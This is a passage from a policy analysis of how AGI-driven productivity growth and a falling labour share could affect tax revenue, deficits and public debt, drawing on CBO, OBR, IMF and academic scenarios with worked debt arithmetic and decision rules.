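CBO has long published rules of thumb for how the budget changes if one input differs slightly from its forecast. *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* estimates that inflation 0.1 percentage points higher than expected would add $263 billion to deficits over 2025 to 2034. The rules are roughly symmetrical, so inflation lower by the same amount would reduce deficits by about as much. They suit small errors, but multiplying them by 30 would misrepresent AGI, because a change of that size in productivity growth would also move interest rates, employment and the mix of taxable income.

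CBO has sometimes replaced the whole economic forecast. *A Presentation on the Budgetary Implications of Economic Scenarios* (Swagel, 2022) showed how CBO's July 2021 budget projections would have differed under two alternative forecasts, one with higher interest rates and one with lower. This approach is closer to what an AGI case needs, because all the economic inputs can change together.

In September 2026, CBO calculated what would happen if the average interest rate on federal debt rose gradually to one percentage point above the baseline. According to Bureaucracy Times' *CBO Tests a One-Point Interest-Rate Increase* (2026), debt would reach 222 per cent of GDP in 2056 instead of 175 per cent. CBO included some feedback effects. Heavier government borrowing leaves less money for private investment, which slows growth, and rising debt pushes interest rates up further. But CBO did not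 model the most important factor, the cause of the initial rise, and cautioned that any real cause would have its own effects on the economy and the budget. Higher tax revenue might follow if rates rose because investors expected an AI boom, but it would not if they rose because investors had lost confidence in the government.

Spending rules need the same attention. The OBR projects that benefits other than the state pension will cost around 6 per cent of GDP in fifty years if they rise with earnings, but about 3 per cent if they rise with prices. Under AGI, the choice could matter within a few years, and benefits linked to earnings might no longer keep pace with the economy. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, where GDP rises much more than average wages, a benefit tied to wages would shrink by about a sixth relative to GDP per person by 2030. An analyst should calculate the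 budget with and without this relative fall, since voters might not accept it.

It would also be optimistic to assume that governments will correct their finances promptly. Eight of the UK's nine sets of fiscal rules since 2010 aimed to get some measure of debt to fall, yet underlying debt has risen by 24 per cent of GDP over 15 years. The OBR attributes the rise partly to the pandemic and the energy crisis, and partly to governments abandoning planned tax rises and spending cuts. In the United States, CBO's projection for debt in 2055 rose from 156 to 172 per cent of GDP in under a year, partly because of a single tax and spending law. That comparison comes from *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits.

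### Why timing matters more than the end point

The first section gave an approximate formula for the change in debt. The exact version, with debt and the primary balance as percentages of GDP, is:

next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) − primary balance

The interest rate r and the growth rate g must both be real (adjusted for inflation) or both nominal. A primary deficit counts as a negative balance, so it adds to debt.

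Suppose a government has debt of 100 per cent of GDP and a primary deficit of 2 per cent of GDP a year. The United States is close to this position, and CBO expects its primary deficits to average 2.1 per cent over thirty years. With a real interest rate of 1.5 per cent and growth of 1.8 per cent, debt after one year is 100 × 1.015 / 1.018 + 2, or 101.7 per cent of GDP. The table repeats the calculation for ten years in three cases.

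| Case | Real interest rate | Real growth | Debt after five years | Debt after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1.5% | 1.8% | 108% | 117% |
| Fast growth, cheap borrowing | 1.5% | 4.8% | 95% | 90% |
| Interest rates rise first | 4.5% | 1.8% for five years, then 4.8% | 125% | 133% |

The second case is a sensitivity test that changes only growth, and the public finances improve a great deal. In the third case, growth eventually reaches the same pace, but debt ends 43 points higher because the faster growth starts five years later and the interest rate is three points higher throughout. If investors expected the boom, they might push rates up before growth arrived.

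In year ten of the third case, growth exceeds the interest rate by 0.3 points, as it does in the ordinary case, so looking at that year alone would not reveal the problem. If both rates had risen by three points at the same time, whether in year one or year six, debt would have ended near 117 per cent. The extra 16 points of debt all come from the five years when interest rates had risen but growth had not.

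Those could also be the years when workers lost their jobs. If lower tax receipts and higher benefit spending doubled the primary deficit to 4 per cent until growth picked up, debt would end near 143 per cent. Phillip Swagel, CBO's director, estimates that each extra point on the debt ratio raises long-term interest rates by 0.015 percentage points, as Ma (2026) reported in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*. On that estimate, 16 extra points of debt would raise long-term rates by about a quarter of a point.

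All these cases assume that the new interest rate applies to the whole debt at once. In practice, most government bonds pay a fixed rate until they mature, so only new borrowing and refinanced debt cost more straight away. If the average rate on the debt closes a fifth of its gap to the market rate each year, debt in the third case ends near 121 per cent instead of 133. The average rate would still be rising in year ten, so part of the cost would come later.

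A government could therefore prepare by issuing long-term bonds before rates rise, though this would cost more if long-term bonds carried higher rates than short-term ones. The OBR notes that the UK and other advanced economies have instead recently shortened the maturity of their new borrowing, which exposes them to a rise in rates sooner.

Some spending also depends on the path of the economy. Under the UK's "triple lock", the state pension rises each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 per cent. The government originally expected this to cost £5.2 billion a year more by 2029-30 than linking the pension to earnings alone. The OBR now expects £15.5 billion, because inflation has been more volatile and earnings growth weaker. The pension rises with earnings but doesn't fall when they do. If wages climbed and then collapsed, as they do in Korinek and Suh's AGI cases,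 the pension would rise just before tax revenue from wages fell. An analyst who used average wage growth over the whole period would miss this.

### Working backwards from failure

In an ordinary stress test, the analyst chooses a shock and calculates the damage. In a reverse stress test, the analyst first decides what counts as failure, then looks for events that could cause it. British regulators began requiring banks to do this after the 2008 financial crisis. The method suits AGI because the analyst can start without guessing which version of the technology will arrive.

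Failure is harder to define for a government than for a bank. It could mean that investors refuse to refinance maturing bonds at a rate the government can afford, or that benefits do not reach people on time. No debt ratio reliably marks the first kind of failure. In its 2023 long-term scenarios, CBO gave no specific results once debt passed 250 per cent of GDP, because the effects of such high debt were too uncertain. CBO did not regard 250 per cent as a tipping point, and said it could not confidently predict whether or when an abrupt change would occur.

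Suppose government debt starts at 100 per cent of GDP, and the finance ministry treats reaching 130 per cent within ten years as failure. Several combinations of conditions lead to that outcome.

| Average primary deficit, % of GDP | Interest rate minus growth rate that takes debt to 130% |
|---|---|
| 2% | +0.9 points |
| 3% | 0 |
| 4% | −0.9 points |

The last row is the most useful for AGI planning. The budget fails even though the economy looks healthy, with growth almost a percentage point above the interest rate. The ministry would ask what could produce a primary deficit of 4 per cent in a growing economy. One possible cause is a shift of income from wages to more lightly taxed capital while spending keeps pace with GDP, as in the invented example in the first section. Another is a permanent new benefit for displaced workers. In both cases, officials could watch for an early sign,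 such as tax receipts from wages growing more slowly than GDP.

The same arithmetic can start from a fiscal goal and work back to the growth required. In *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026), CRFB calculated that US growth would have to average 3.3 per cent a year to hold debt at 100 per cent of GDP, and 7.2 per cent to balance the budget by 2036. CBO projects 1.8 per cent. Swagel's rough estimate for stabilising debt was higher, at 5 to 6 per cent, although he cautioned against doing such sums on the spot.

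The debt equation helps to explain the gap. With debt at 100 per cent and a primary deficit of 2 per cent, growth has to exceed the interest rate by about two points to stabilise the debt ratio. Swagel assumed interest rates of 4 to 5 per cent before inflation, so the required growth rate is high. CRFB's lower figure probably reflects lower interest rates and a primary deficit that shrinks as revenue grows. CRFB also assumes broad-based growth and warns that the economy would have to grow significantly faster if most of the gains went to capital, as many AGI scenarios imply.

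Reverse stress testing identifies dangerous combinations but does not show how likely they are. A team asked for possible causes may list only the ones it already worries about, so including people with different views of AI would help. The ministry should also record causes unrelated to AI, since a preparation that works against several causes is easier to justify.

### Choosing preparations without agreed odds

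The ministry eventually has to decide how much to spend. The usual method is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of the losses in each scenario multiplied by their probabilities. Nobody knows the probability of AGI, but the decision may not require a precise figure. The losses below are invented and include the cost of each option.

| Option | Loss if AGI does not arrive, % of a year's GDP | Loss if AGI arrives, % of a year's GDP |
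|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 12 |
| Build a payment system and draft new tax laws | 0.3 | 6 |
| Replace much of the tax system now | 5 | 2 |

If the probability of AGI is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 1.2 per cent of GDP from waiting, 0.87 per cent from preparing and 4.7 per cent from replacing the taxes. Preparing has the lowest expected loss at any probability between about 5 and 54 per cent, so officials who put the chance of AGI at 10 per cent and at 40 per cent could agree to prepare.

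The method works less well when one scenario is catastrophic. If the loss under AGI were 1,000 per cent of GDP, raising its probability from 0.1 to 1 per cent would raise the expected loss from 1 to 10 per cent of GDP. The result would depend almost entirely on which probability was chosen, and no evidence can settle that choice.

Some economists prefer a robust option, one that gives tolerable results in every scenario, whatever the odds. If the ministry could tolerate a loss of up to 7 per cent of GDP, both preparing and replacing the taxes would pass, and preparing would cost far less if AGI never came. A stricter rule is to choose the option whose worst loss is smallest. The ministry would then replace the taxes, even if the chance of AGI were one in a thousand, because the worst loss would be 5 per cent of GDP, compared with 6 per cent for preparing. A third rule is to measure how far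 each option falls short of the best choice in each scenario, and pick the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfalls are 10 percentage points for waiting, 4 for preparing and 5 for replacing the taxes, so under this rule the ministry would prepare.

The results of all the rules that ignore probability depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, so an official could justify more spending by adding a worse scenario, or no spending by leaving AGI out. It therefore makes sense to calculate the probability at which each option becomes worthwhile, and to use a robustness rule when the range of plausible probabilities straddles that point. The ministry can also prepare in stages, paying for the cheap steps now and leaving the expensive ones until the indicators change, provided it could still finish them in time.

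Lower debt would help in almost any bad scenario, with or without AI, but it is expensive. Bureaucracy Times reports CBO's estimate that holding US debt at 101 per cent of GDP until 2056 would require primary deficits to average 0.2 per cent of GDP. Over the first decade, primary deficits would have to be about $7.3 trillion smaller than projected. A payment system or a draft law costs far less, though it protects against fewer risks.

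### CBO's eight scenarios

CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* (May 2025) compares eight alternatives with CBO's thirty-year baseline, in which debt rises from 100 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 156 per cent in 2055. Six of the alternatives have different economic conditions and two have different budgets. The 2024 edition had the same split, and debt in its baseline reached 166 per cent of GDP in 2054. American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's Long-Term Alternative Scenarios Report* gives the 2024 results in detail.

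| CBO scenario, 2024 edition | Debt in 2054, % of GDP | GDP in 2054, compared with baseline | Interest rates in 2054, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth 0.5 points a year faster | 124 | +17% | +0.5 points |
| TFP growth 0.5 points a year slower | 211 | −14% | −0.5 points |
| Interest rates rise further above baseline each year | 217 | −2% | +1.8 points |
| Interest rates fall further below baseline each year | 129 | +2% | −1.8 points |
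| Government borrowing displaces twice as much private investment | 307 | −19% | +2.0 points |
| Government borrowing displaces no private investment | 130 | +6% | −0.7 points |
| Revenue and discretionary spending at their 30-year average shares of GDP | 294 | −5% | +0.8 points |
| Debt held at 99% of GDP | 99 | +3% | −0.4 points |

CBO's scenarios go further than simple sensitivity tests because they let a change in one variable affect others. For example, faster productivity growth raises interest rates, which offsets part of the fiscal gain. The assumption about private investment produces the widest range of results, though it gets little public attention.

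The scenarios are far too mild and gradual to represent AGI. In the fast-productivity case, GDP is 17 per cent above the baseline after thirty years. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI produces about the same gain by the start of 2029. CBO's interest rates also move by only about 0.05 percentage points a year, so they take twenty years to change by one point. Actual rates have moved faster. In September 2026 the ten-year Treasury yield was 5.2 per cent, against the 4.1 per cent that CBO had projected as the average for the year, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026), a release from its senior Democrat, Jeff Merkley.

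CBO tested a quicker change in October. In *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026), CRFB reports that interest rates averaging half a point above the baseline would raise debt in 2036 from 120 per cent of GDP to 124 per cent, and rates averaging 1.5 points above it would raise debt to 133 per cent.

None of the eight scenarios in the table changes how national income divides between wages and profits. CBO also offers a workbook that lets users vary productivity growth, labour force growth, interest rates and inflation. For an AGI case, the workbook would need a fifth variable, the labour share, with separate effective tax rates for wages and for different kinds of capital income. It would also need yearly paths for each variable, so users could make interest rates rise before growth does.

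The productivity input would be easier to change. *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz, 2025) explains that CBO bases long-run TFP growth on a weighted average of the past 25 years, then adds the effects of changes that differ greatly from that period. AI could be one such change. Swagel has said that the economic forecasts due in early 2027 will incorporate CBO's views on AI and show stronger growth, though not enough to close the deficit.

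A single legislator can prompt a tail-risk analysis. CBO produced its September interest-rate test because Merkley asked for it in a letter published by the Senate Budget Committee. Another member could ask for a scenario with fast growth and a falling labour share.

### The OBR's stress tests and the lesson of the pandemic

The OBR has borrowed severe scenarios from other institutions. The stress test in its *Fiscal risks report* (2017) used the Bank of England's scenario for testing banks, in which GDP falls by 4.7 per cent. City AM's *Budget watchdogs warn another financial crisis would destroy government deficit plans* reported that in this scenario the deficit would be £158.5 billion higher than forecast within five years. The stress test in the *Fiscal risks report* (2019) built on the IMF's scenarios for a UK departure from the European Union without a deal.

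Borrowing a scenario saves work and makes it harder to accuse the OBR of choosing a shock to suit an argument. For AGI, the OBR could start from the scenarios of GO-Science or the Anthropic Institute, but it would have to add more than it did for a recession. A bank stress test comes with paths for output, unemployment and interest rates, and the tax system stays recognisable. An AGI test would also need paths for wages, profits and the location of those profits, because the UK cannot easily tax income that arises abroad.

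The OBR's first two risk reports listed more than 90 fiscal risks, but neither looked in any detail at a global pandemic. The OBR admitted this in its *Fiscal risks report* (2021), after Covid-19 had caused enormous public borrowing. The earlier reports had correctly concluded that major shocks were inevitable even if nobody could predict them, but this gave the Treasury little help in planning for a pandemic. A line about AI in a long list of risks would be just as little help in planning for AI.

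The OBR has since studied a few large risks in depth in each report. In 2025 these were pensions, the government's balance sheet and climate change. The OBR could expand its short 2026 analysis of AI and the labour share into a similar study by combining the shift in income with paths for growth, interest rates and benefit spending. Much of that study would have to cover the first five years, whereas the 2026 report looks fifty years ahead.

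British rules also require the Treasury to respond to the OBR's report. The Treasury took about nine months to answer the 2024 report and four to answer the 2025 one. The *Government Response to 2025 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* includes acting now on long-term pressures in the government's strategy. To turn an AGI study into a contingency plan, a response would have to name the department in charge, the indicator that would prompt action and the laws or systems to prepare.

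### The IMF's guidance on fiscal risks

The IMF's 2016 policy paper *Analyzing and Managing Fiscal Risks* recommended that governments run fiscal stress tests, because a single shock can hit revenue, spending and the value of public assets at the same time. It also advised them to reduce the risks they could control, transfer or share others, and set money aside for some of the rest. This general advice already provides most of a method for AGI. For instance, a government could reduce its reliance on wage taxes or acquire shares that would gain value if profits rose.

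The IMF's framework for judging whether a country's debt is sustainable includes extra tests for specific risks, such as a banking crisis, a natural disaster or a swing in commodity prices. Staff can base the size of these shocks on past ones, but no country has experienced AGI, so an AGI test would have to take its shocks from a model and show how the results changed with the assumptions. It would also need more than one version, since a country that exports AI services could gain tax revenue from the same event that shrank an importer's tax base.

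## What published AI scenarios show for tax revenue and public debt

In 2026 the OBR and several groups of economists published estimates that include a shift from wages to profits, which CBO's scenarios leave out. In most of the US estimates, AI slows the rise in debt but doesn't stop it. But the improvement often depends on public spending shrinking relative to the economy, and it can disappear if the profits from AI go to owners abroad.

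### A falling wage share in the UK

The simplest calculation is a box in the OBR's July 2026 report. In the OBR's baseline, wages and salaries stay at 40 per cent of GDP for fifty years and tax stays at about 38 per cent. In the alternative, wages and salaries fall to 20 per cent of GDP between 2030-31 and 2075-76, and profits gain what workers lose. The OBR puts the average effective tax rate at 46 per cent on wages and 27 per cent on profits, so:

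loss of tax = 20 × (0.46 − 0.27) = 3.8 per cent of GDP

Tax revenue falls to just under 35 per cent of GDP. Over the same period, the OBR already expects spending other than debt interest to rise by 9 per cent of GDP.

The OBR assumes that AI halves the wage share without changing GDP, which isolates the effect of the tax rates but leaves out the main benefit of AI. If AI also made GDP 11 per cent larger than in the baseline, the lower tax share would bring in as much money as in the baseline. In the OBR's higher-productivity case, where GDP ends almost 17 per cent above the baseline, revenue would be higher in real terms even with the lower wage share. But if spending on public services kept pace with the larger economy, as the OBR usually assumes, the deficit would still be wider by 3.8 per cent of GDP.

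The 46 per cent tax rate on wages looks too high. The OBR counts all income tax and National Insurance (the UK's payroll tax) as taxes on wages. Together they raise about 18.5 per cent of GDP, which is 46 per cent of a wage bill worth 40 per cent of GDP. But people also pay income tax on pensions, rent, dividends and self-employed earnings, so the rate on wages must be lower. At 40 per cent, for example, the loss would be 2.6 per cent of GDP. However, the OBR also assumes that existing taxes would capture all the extra profits, and it warns that they might not, which would make the loss larger.

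The OBR describes the scenario as highly stylised, with a fall in the wage share at the upper end of what economists have modelled. The scenario estimates only the effect on tax receipts. If the 3.8-point loss of receipts built up evenly over 45 years, it would average 1.9 per cent of GDP a year and add about 85 per cent of GDP to debt by 2075-76, even if the effects of growth and interest rates on the debt ratio cancelled out.

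### Four scenarios for US debt

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) gives the most detailed US estimates. It starts from the Congressional Budget Office's thirty-year projection, in which federal debt rises from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056, and adds faster total factor productivity growth in private business. All four of its cases assume that policy does not respond to AI.

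| Scenario | Extra TFP growth, points a year | Workers who lose their place | Who receives the extra income | GDP in 2056, compared with baseline | Debt in 2056, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared growth | 0.5 | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | −39 points |
| 2. More inequality | 0.5 | None | The richest fifth, from work and capital | +16% | −49 points |
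| 3. Job losses | 0.5 | 2% | The richest fifth, from work and capital | +16% | −49 points |
| 4. Capital wins | 1.0 | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | +35% | −49 points |

Debt still rises a great deal, to 136 per cent of GDP in the first scenario and 126 per cent in the others.

In the first scenario, higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of the 39 points, and the combined effect of a larger GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt accounts for another 7. The other 30 come from public spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security, the US state pension, rises only with prices once people have retired, so their pensions fall behind wages. Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year, rises only with inflation for the first ten years. It falls from 6.1 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 per cent in 2056.

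Dynan and colleagues doubt that this would happen. Defence spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades, and other discretionary spending has shown none for six. If pensioners fell steadily further behind workers, voters might also see that as a cut rather than a continuation of current policy. If spending kept its share of GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain, and debt would reach roughly 166 per cent of GDP.

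In the second scenario, debt falls by a further 10 points because the rich pay higher tax rates. Federal taxes take 20.6 per cent of the income of all households and 25.9 per cent of the income of the richest fifth. The third scenario has the same result because it assumes that other workers make up for the lost labour, so GDP doesn't change, and because the calculation leaves out extra benefit payments to people without jobs.

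The fourth scenario has twice as much extra productivity growth but no further improvement in debt, because capital owners receive all the extra income and pay only 15 per cent of it in tax. If some of that income went to well-paid workers and the average tax rate stayed at 25.9 per cent, debt would be 94 points below the baseline and lower than it is today.

That 15 per cent comes from several rough assumptions. Dynan and colleagues assume that half of the new capital income comes from investments that only just cover their cost of funding, which are taxed at about 10 per cent. The other half comes from existing assets and unusually high profits, on which corporate and capital gains taxes together take 28 per cent. The average is 19 per cent, which they reduce to 15 to allow for evasion. If a few dominant AI firms earned most of the new income as unusually high profits, the rate would be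 nearer 22 per cent after the same allowance, and debt would fall further.

Spending is an even bigger uncertainty in this scenario. Slow-growing spending saved 30 points in the first scenario, and doubling that gives a rough 60 points here, more than the whole 49-point improvement. If Congress kept spending in line with GDP, the much faster growth might not reduce debt at all.

### Public services that grow with the economy

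*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this choice about spending. Its task-based model of the 27 EU countries has a private sector and a tax-funded sector that provides services such as health care and education. In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services, and each newly automated task initially costs 20 per cent less. Tax rates stay the same, and other public spending keeps its share of the economy.

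They compare two rules for public services. If services expand as much as people want when they grow richer, output rises by 12 per cent but the primary deficit widens by nearly 1 per cent of output. If the government provides the same services as before, output rises by 14 per cent and the deficit narrows by 1.5 per cent. Services could grow by 7.3 per cent without widening the deficit, which is less than the 11.3 per cent people would want.

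Nearly all of the increase in the deficit in the first case comes from the shift of income from labour to capital. The labour share falls by a little over 4 points, so the result implies a gap of about 20 points between the tax rates on labour and capital, close to the OBR's 19. William Baumol's "cost disease", a long-standing concern among economists, adds less than 0.1 per cent of output to the deficit in this model. It occurs when wages rise across the economy and make labour-intensive services such as nursing relatively expensive.

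The deficit widens more than three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands, mainly because Slovakia and Greece have a larger gap between their taxes on labour and capital. If governments raised cash benefits only in line with prices or wages, which grow more slowly than output, the saving would more than offset the wider deficit in every EU-wide scenario. As in the United States, the budget would improve because people who depend on the state would receive a smaller share of the economy.

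A 20 per cent saving on 5 per cent of tasks cuts costs by only about 1 per cent. Most of the 12 per cent growth therefore comes from extra capital, which Bastani and colleagues assume the rest of the world will supply in any amount at an unchanged price. When they fix the amount of capital instead, wages fall and the budget effects are smaller but in the same direction.

### The cost of displaced workers

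None of these estimates includes help for people who lose their jobs. In May 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, added such help to a simple model of the US economy. In the model, productivity grows by 2.5 per cent a year to 2030, the median expectation of surveyed economists according to Angelo (2026) in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*. Axios reported the results in *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*.

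| Budget Lab case | Federal debt in 2035, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| No AI productivity surge | 118 |
| Surge with full employment | 100.3 |
| Surge, fewer people working, support of $5,500 a year for each displaced worker | 108 |
| Surge, fewer people working, support of $42,000 a year for each displaced worker | 112 |

The lower payment is about what the government now spends per unemployed person, and the higher one matches average retirement benefits. With full employment, the deficit falls to 3.7 per cent of GDP in 2035, compared with 6.2 per cent without the surge, and debt stays close to its present level.

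Withholding support from displaced workers would probably do little to stabilise the debt, although Angelo concluded that stabilising it would require this. Raising support by $36,500 per worker adds 4 percentage points to the ratio of debt to GDP, so the first $5,500 probably adds only about 0.6 points. Without any support, debt would still reach about 107 per cent of GDP, because people who have stopped working produce less and pay less tax. Getting them into new jobs would help the budget much more than refusing them benefits, provided the retraining was not too expensive.

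Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution, looked at a wider set of costs. They estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could reduce the annual US deficit from roughly 6 to 2 per cent of GDP by 2036. They then modelled four versions of the AI boom, one with broad gains, one that disrupts jobs, one that mainly improves health, and one that combines all three. Five side effects could take back more than half of the improvement. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gave some of the details:

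- Better medicine could add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036.
- Income could shift from wages to more lightly taxed capital.
- About 6 million fewer people could be in the workforce, and more could claim food or disability benefits.
- Higher interest rates could add about $60 billion to the cost of servicing federal debt.
- An arms race in AI could add more than $350 billion to defence spending over the decade.

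The last two are small compared with Bove's figure of $2.2 trillion for the full improvement. At the Budget Lab's figure of $42,000 each, 3 million more retired people would cost about $130 billion a year. Most of the loss therefore probably comes from fewer people working and lower taxes on capital, the same two effects that matter most in the other US studies. Harris and colleagues also found that the assumed growth rate affects the deficit far more than any other variable, so the accuracy of their result depends heavily on their guess about productivity.

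Smaller productivity gains would improve public finances less. Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget?* estimated that if AI made US GDP 1.9 per cent larger by 2035, the deficit would fall by only 0.3 per cent of GDP. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Boom Could Ease Debt Pressures, But Won't Solve Fiscal Crises* (2026) reported an estimate by the OECD and economists working with Reuters that debt in rich countries as a group would reach about 140 per cent of GDP in 2036 with a productivity boost from AI and about 150 per cent without it.

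### Why a shift of income can raise or cut revenue

A shift of income towards the rich raises revenue in Dynan and colleagues' second scenario, while a shift towards profits reduces it in the OBR's. These results are compatible because revenue depends on who receives the income and in what form. At the tax rates Dynan and colleagues use, the US federal government would collect the following amounts from an extra $100 of income.

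| Who receives the extra $100 | Federal tax |
|---|---|
| Households in general | $20.60 |
| The richest fifth, from work and capital | $25.90 |
| The richest fifth, all from capital | $15.00 |

The effect on revenue also depends on whether the income is new. New capital income adds to revenue even when taxed at 15 per cent, though less than new wages would. But when an existing £100 moves from wages to profits, the UK government loses £19 in tax at the OBR's rates. An AI boom would both create new income and move existing income from wages to profits, so the net effect would depend on how much new income it created for each job it replaced.

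A second Budget Lab study, by John Iselin and Ryan Nunn and quoted in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), separated these effects. It found that rapid growth from AI could raise federal revenue in 2030 by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 per cent. The gain would be about twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. Revenue would also rise with inequality among workers, because high earners pay higher rates. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), the deficit CBO expects in 2030 is about ten times the $216 billion.

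Past booms show that capital income can bring in a lot of tax when share prices rise and people sell. Bove cites earlier Brookings research showing that annual US tax revenue rose by 2.2 per cent of GDP during the 1990s boom, mainly because of capital gains. But much of that fiscal gain disappeared within a decade. Owners can also postpone the tax for years by not selling.

ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, argues that fears for the tax base are exaggerated. It calculates that the US labour share would have to fall from 57 to about 52 per cent in a single year before tax revenue fell, and that growth would make up the loss by the following year. Over the past 73 years, the labour share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year.

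This is a reasonable argument against expecting revenue to collapse in dollar terms. But the budget can still worsen if spending rises faster than revenue, as it does in Bastani and colleagues' first case. The historical average is also a poor guide to AGI. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the labour share falls by about 15 percentage points in under four years, although very fast growth would probably still keep total revenue from falling.

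### Profits booked abroad

All the US studies assume that the owners of AI pay tax in the country where people use it, which would be a much less safe assumption elsewhere. The Windfall Trust modelled an average OECD country, and its summary of the work, *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, describes six scenarios. Total tax revenue over ten years is roughly flat in the best scenario and falls by up to 15 per cent in the worst. The loss reaches 28 per cent after relatively modest support for displaced workers.

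Revenue can fall so far because income shifts from wages to profits, many of those profits belong to foreign companies, and some of the benefit reaches consumers as free or cheaper services, which give the government no income to tax. The Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world* reported that 12 per cent of workers lose their jobs in the "low impact" scenario, yet the budget hardly changes because domestic firms and consumers keep most of the gains.

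Modeling an average country is convenient but hides the difference between countries that sell AI services and countries that buy them. Ieong and colleagues acknowledge that results would vary widely, and they offer a simulator where users can enter their own figures.

The OBR's numbers can be used to estimate roughly what this could cost the UK. If half of the 20 points of GDP lost by workers went to foreign AI firms as fees, and the UK collected no tax on it, the government's net loss would be 6.5 per cent of the original GDP instead of 3.8. It would lose 9.2 points of tax on wages and gain only 2.7 on profits. If all 20 points went abroad, also untaxed, the loss would be 9.2 per cent.

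Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect in the EU. If foreigners finance all the extra capital, the deficit widens even when the government freezes public services. The foreign owners spend their income at home, so EU countries also lose consumption tax. If the rules let the owners' home countries tax the capital income, EU countries lose that revenue too.

Changing corporation tax might not solve the problem. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates an automating economy and assumes that foreign AI owners collect about an eighth of output as licence fees. Ordinary corporate taxes miss most of this money because a fee paid to a foreign supplier is a business cost, not local profit. Taxes on robots or computing power also miss most of it. A country could instead tax AI companies' local sales or withhold part of the fee before it leaves the country. Without such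 a tax, foreign owners in the simulation gradually buy up about 70 per cent of the country's capital.

Wossnig presents these results as rankings of taxes under the model's assumptions, not as forecasts. The simulation also largely leaves out politics, which may be the harder problem. According to the Financial Times, President Trump's rejection of a global minimum tax on corporate profits shows how difficult an international agreement would be. A country that acted alone would risk retaliation, and AI companies could pass some of the tax on to their customers.

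### Taxes that could replace taxes on work

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, ask which taxes would still work if AI replaced most human labour. In the first of the two stages they describe, machines displace workers but people still do nearly all the consuming. They conclude that consumption taxes could then become the main source of revenue. A government would collect them from anyone who spent money, whether that money came from wages, dividends or a state payment.

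They also expect a stronger case for taxing some goods more heavily than others. Economists often advise against this, partly because an income tax can redistribute money while interfering less with what people buy. That argument is weaker when few people have earnings to tax.

The UK could raise its existing value-added tax, which brings in about 7 per cent of GDP at a standard rate of 20 per cent. Recovering the 3.8 per cent of GDP in the OBR's scenario would take a rate of about 30 per cent, if people's spending did not change. The United States has no national consumption tax and would have to create one.

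A consumption tax still has gaps. Wealthy owners who save most of their profits would pay little for many years, while displaced workers needed help. Foreign owners would mostly spend their profits elsewhere. Poorer households spend more of their income, so the tax would also take a larger share of it unless the government returned some of the money. According to Dynan and colleagues, Korinek and Lockwood propose using the tax to pay for a universal basic income. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for every American would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

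In the second stage, autonomous AGI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources themselves, for example to build more chips and power stations. Human consumption could then be too small a share of the economy for taxes on it to fund the government. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing the AGI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch from a growing stock. The best tax rate depends on how much people value the future, because higher taxes now leave less for growth.

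Suppose the machines are worth 100 and would grow by 10 per cent a year without tax. An annual tax of 8 per cent of their value would reduce that growth to 2 per cent, while a tax of 3 per cent would reduce it to 7 per cent. The lower rate raises less at first, but after about 21 years it raises more each year. An impatient society would choose the higher rate. A society with millions of unemployed people to support might also choose it, which is one reason the theory gives less guidance for the transition than for the distant future.

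More familiar proposals would tax robots, computing power or tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. Hebous and Klemm (2026), in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, oppose taxes aimed specifically at AI because people would ultimately bear the cost. They prefer to tax unusually high profits in the digital economy and to fix the rules on cross-border income. Falling prices would also make a fixed tax per token hard to set. Wossnig quotes a critic's estimate that the price per token has fallen about 200-fold a year. At that pace, a fixed tax equal to 10 per cent of today's price would be 20 times the price a year later. A tax set as a percentage of sales would avoid this problem.

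### How far the budget studies are from AGI

None of the studies that estimate tax revenue or public debt includes growth as fast as economic models of AGI produce. Dynan and colleagues assume the largest long-run increase, adding at most one percentage point a year to TFP growth.

| Source | Largest effect on output | Includes public accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| OBR, reduced labour share | None | Tax only |
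| Bastani and colleagues | +14%, with no date | Tax and primary deficit |
| Dynan and colleagues | +35% after thirty years | Tax, spending and debt |
| Anthropic Institute, extreme scenario | +32% by the start of 2030 | No |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI cases | Growth of 18% a year | No |

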